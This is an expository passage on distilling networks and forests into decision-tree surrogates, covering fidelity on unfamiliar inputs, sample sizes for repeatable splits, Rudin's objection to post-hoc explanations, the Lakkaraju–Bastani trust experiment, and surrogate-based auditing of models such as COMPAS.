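A tree's score on familiar data can be a poor guide to how well it matches the network on unfamiliar inputs. For example, the tree with 50 leaves matches the two-unit network on 99% of the unit square, but they disagree at the point (3, −1), outside the square, and data from the square could not have revealed this. At that point, x1 + x2 − 1 is 1, so the network classifies it as positive. The tree sends the point to its last column, where it classifies points as positive only if x2 is above 0.02, so it classifies this one as negative.

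Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same pattern in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets and completing code, then simplified their internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on data that differed from it systematically. Sometimes the original handled the new cases correctly and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. The simplified models were not trees, but the result suggests that any surrogate tested only on familiar inputs may match its network less closely on unfamiliar ones.

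### How many samples make a tree repeatable?

Fitting a tree to the same network twice, with different made-up inputs, may produce two different trees. Readers who saw only one could mistake an effect of sampling for a property of the network. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) developed a test for this in *Approximation Trees*. At each node, they estimate the chance that a fresh sample would lead to a different split, and they draw more inputs until that chance is small.

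Consider a network whose class boundary is x1 + 0.9x2 = 0.95, slightly tilted from the diagonal, with inputs uniform over the unit square. The test x1 > 0.5 leaves a Gini impurity of 0.349, and x2 > 0.5 leaves 0.399, so x1 leads by 0.05. A sample of n inputs estimates this lead with a variance of about 0.5/n. A second sample has an error of its own, so the gap between the two estimates has twice that variance. If the first sample shows a lead of d, the chance that the second would reverse the choice is

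P(Z > d / √(2σ²/n))

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ² is 0.5 in this example. With n = 100 and d = 0.05, the chance is 31%. To bring it down to 10%, the program needs

n > 2 × 1.28² × σ² / d²

which is about 660 inputs. The number rises steeply as the two tests become more alike:

| Network's class boundary | Lead of x1 > 0.5 over x2 > 0.5 | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 0.9x2 = 0.95 | 0.05 | 660 |
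| x1 + 0.99x2 = 0.995 | 0.005 | 66,000 |
| x1 + x2 = 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

In practice, a node has many candidate tests, so Zhou, Zhou and Hooker add up the chances that each of the others would score better than the current best. If the total is too high, the program draws more inputs, up to a cap.

They first tried the method on an artificial task with five features and a nearly tree-shaped rule. The teacher was a random forest, which they distilled into a tree 100 times at each of three caps on the number of inputs per node. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the cap was one million. But the trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs on average, and this changed little as the cap rose. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore not have revealed that the structure depended on chance.

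In 100 repeats on each of eight real datasets, a fixed sample nine times the size of the training data gave between 70 and 100 different trees. The test, with up to 500,000 inputs per node, gave between 4 and 41, and the most common tree appeared between 13 and 86 times. Fidelity was similar for both methods. The trees had up to 31 splits, so getting exactly the same tree twice is hard. Even if each split had a 95% chance of coming out the same, all 31 would match only about 20% of the time.

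*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) applies the same reasoning to whole trees instead of single splits. The method generates 100 candidate trees from separate samples and groups those that test the same features at the same nodes. It then draws more inputs until further sampling is unlikely to change which group is best. For trees of depth 3, the share of repeated runs that produced the most common structure rose from 44% to 100% on mammography data, and from 11% to 94% on breast cancer data. At depth 7, the method added no apparent stability on the breast cancer data. The many possible trees predicted almost equally well, and telling them apart would have taken too many inputs.

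The breast cancer data also shows that getting the same tree repeatedly proves little about the teacher. Its features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, and Burger reports a correlation of about 0.998 between mean radius and mean perimeter. Without the stabilizing procedure, some trees tested a radius first and others a perimeter, but with it, 94 of the 100 trees tested the radius first. The procedure reliably picks the feature that scores slightly better, but the teacher forest may still rely on both.

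*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) proves that a split settles on a single choice as the sample grows, assuming greedy search, uniform random inputs and a unique best split. Lu and Lee consider exact ties rare and harmless, since either test would be equally good. That is reasonable for prediction, but a doctor can draw different conclusions from two tied trees about which measurement matters most. Near ties cause almost as much trouble, as the table above shows. Lu and Lee also note that errors spread down the tree, because a small shift in the first threshold changes which inputs reach the later nodes. Their algorithm therefore repeats each split on several samples and keeps the most frequent result.

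All three methods use only the teacher's outputs, so they should work for ReLU networks as well as for forests. But they hold the teacher fixed. Retraining the network on new patients might produce a different tree, and drawing more made-up inputs would not reduce that variation.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should not rely on surrogates for decisions such as parole or medical treatment. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate with 90% fidelity gets a tenth of the model's predictions wrong. If users can't tell which tenth, they can't trust the explanation, and so they can't trust the model either.

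This part of the objection is too strong for a tree that runs alongside the network, because a program can compare the two answers for every input and withhold the explanation whenever they differ. An exact rewrite of the network as a tree would remove the disagreements, but the tree would usually be too large to read. Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can give the right answer using different features from the network, and neither measure helps with that.

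Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. Race had an effect in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can't reproduce the curved effect of age, and its race term may compensate for some of that error. An auditor would have to change only the recorded race and run COMPAS again to find out whether race affects a score directly.

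Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated the opposite error, in which a surrogate hides a feature that the model does use. They built a model for bail decisions from the records of about 32,000 defendants. The model used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, the features that law students had rated most relevant. It was a set of if-then rules, so that some participants could read and judge it directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built three sets of rules that imitated it, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model or one of the imitations.

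| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the relevant features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences were very large. Fidelity can't explain them because it was nearly the same for all three imitations. Participants trusted the model when race and gender were missing from the rules, even though the instructions warned that the rules showed correlations, not causes. The rules could leave out race and gender because other features carried much of the same information.

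Lakkaraju and Bastani chose these rules to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary tree-fitting program would hide a feature. Such a program could hide one by accident, as when it picks the radius over the perimeter. In a small follow-up, six other participants could ask for explanations organized by particular features, such as race, and only one trusted the model. Allowing such requests may be a partial remedy, but users have to know which feature to ask about.

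### Using an interpretable model from the start

Rudin proposes instead to train an interpretable model on the true labels and use it for the decisions. She argues that for tables of meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately on data from Broward County, Florida. Vidal and Ferry use the term Rashomon effect for cases where many different models are equally accurate, and they see this as an opportunity to choose one that people can understand. Because of the same effect, the features a surrogate uses are weak evidence about the features the network uses.

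Rudin also proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal as requiring the organization deploying the black box to prove that no such model exists. This would be hard to prove, because an optimal-tree solver can show that no tree of a certain size does better on the training data, but it can't rule out a scoring system or some other readable model.

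*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends black boxes by turning their explanations into predictors and measuring how much accuracy this loses. The loss was small on the datasets tested, which suggests the explanations captured most of the useful information. But the paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could predict well, and that its method doesn't measure whether people would understand an explanation. Rudin could also reply that a readable surrogate should replace the black box if it predicts almost as well.

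A stronger reply concerns models already in use. A patient or regulator can't choose how a company built its model, and advice to build a different one doesn't help them find out what the existing one does. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train two transparent models to audit a black box. One is trained on the black box's risk scores and the other on actual outcomes. If the first gives more weight to a defendant's age than the second, for example, the black box may be overestimating the effect of age. Auditors need only recorded scores and outcomes, and don't have to run the black box on new inputs.

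Such a comparison between two trees is useful only if each tree is stable, since otherwise they would differ by chance. The data must also include the right features. Tan and colleagues devised a statistical test for missing features and found that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one key feature that COMPAS uses. Even a stable surrogate fitted to that data may attribute the missing feature's effect to something else.

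Auditors who can query a model are better placed, but they still have to trade size against fidelity. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model used only queries to write a formula imitating each of 32 medical models. By R², its formulas were closer to the originals than an analyst's for 28 of the 32. They were least faithful for neural networks, with an average R² of 0.923, and they had a median of 128 terms. A formula that long may help to locate a fault, but it is too long for anyone to follow as an explanation of the whole model. An auditor can also use a surrogate just to generate suspicions, such as an effect of race, and then check each one by changing the inputs to the original model. The surrogate's flaws then matter less, because the evidence comes from the original model.

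The other reply is that a tree trained on a network's outputs can be better than one trained on the true labels, as Frosst and Hinton found with handwritten digits. The tree then replaces the network, so its accuracy on real outcomes matters more than its fidelity to the network. This is compatible with Rudin's position, since people can inspect the model in use, at least if the tree is readable.

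Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distilled a random forest that diagnosed severe depression from 88 questions into a tree that asks a patient at most five, and the tree agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. A clinic could use the tree for a quick first screening without claiming that the forest relies on the same few questions. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker make the same distinction. If the tree makes the predictions, it can explain them even if chance partly determined its structure, but if it is supposed to explain the teacher, repeating the distillation should at least produce the same tree.
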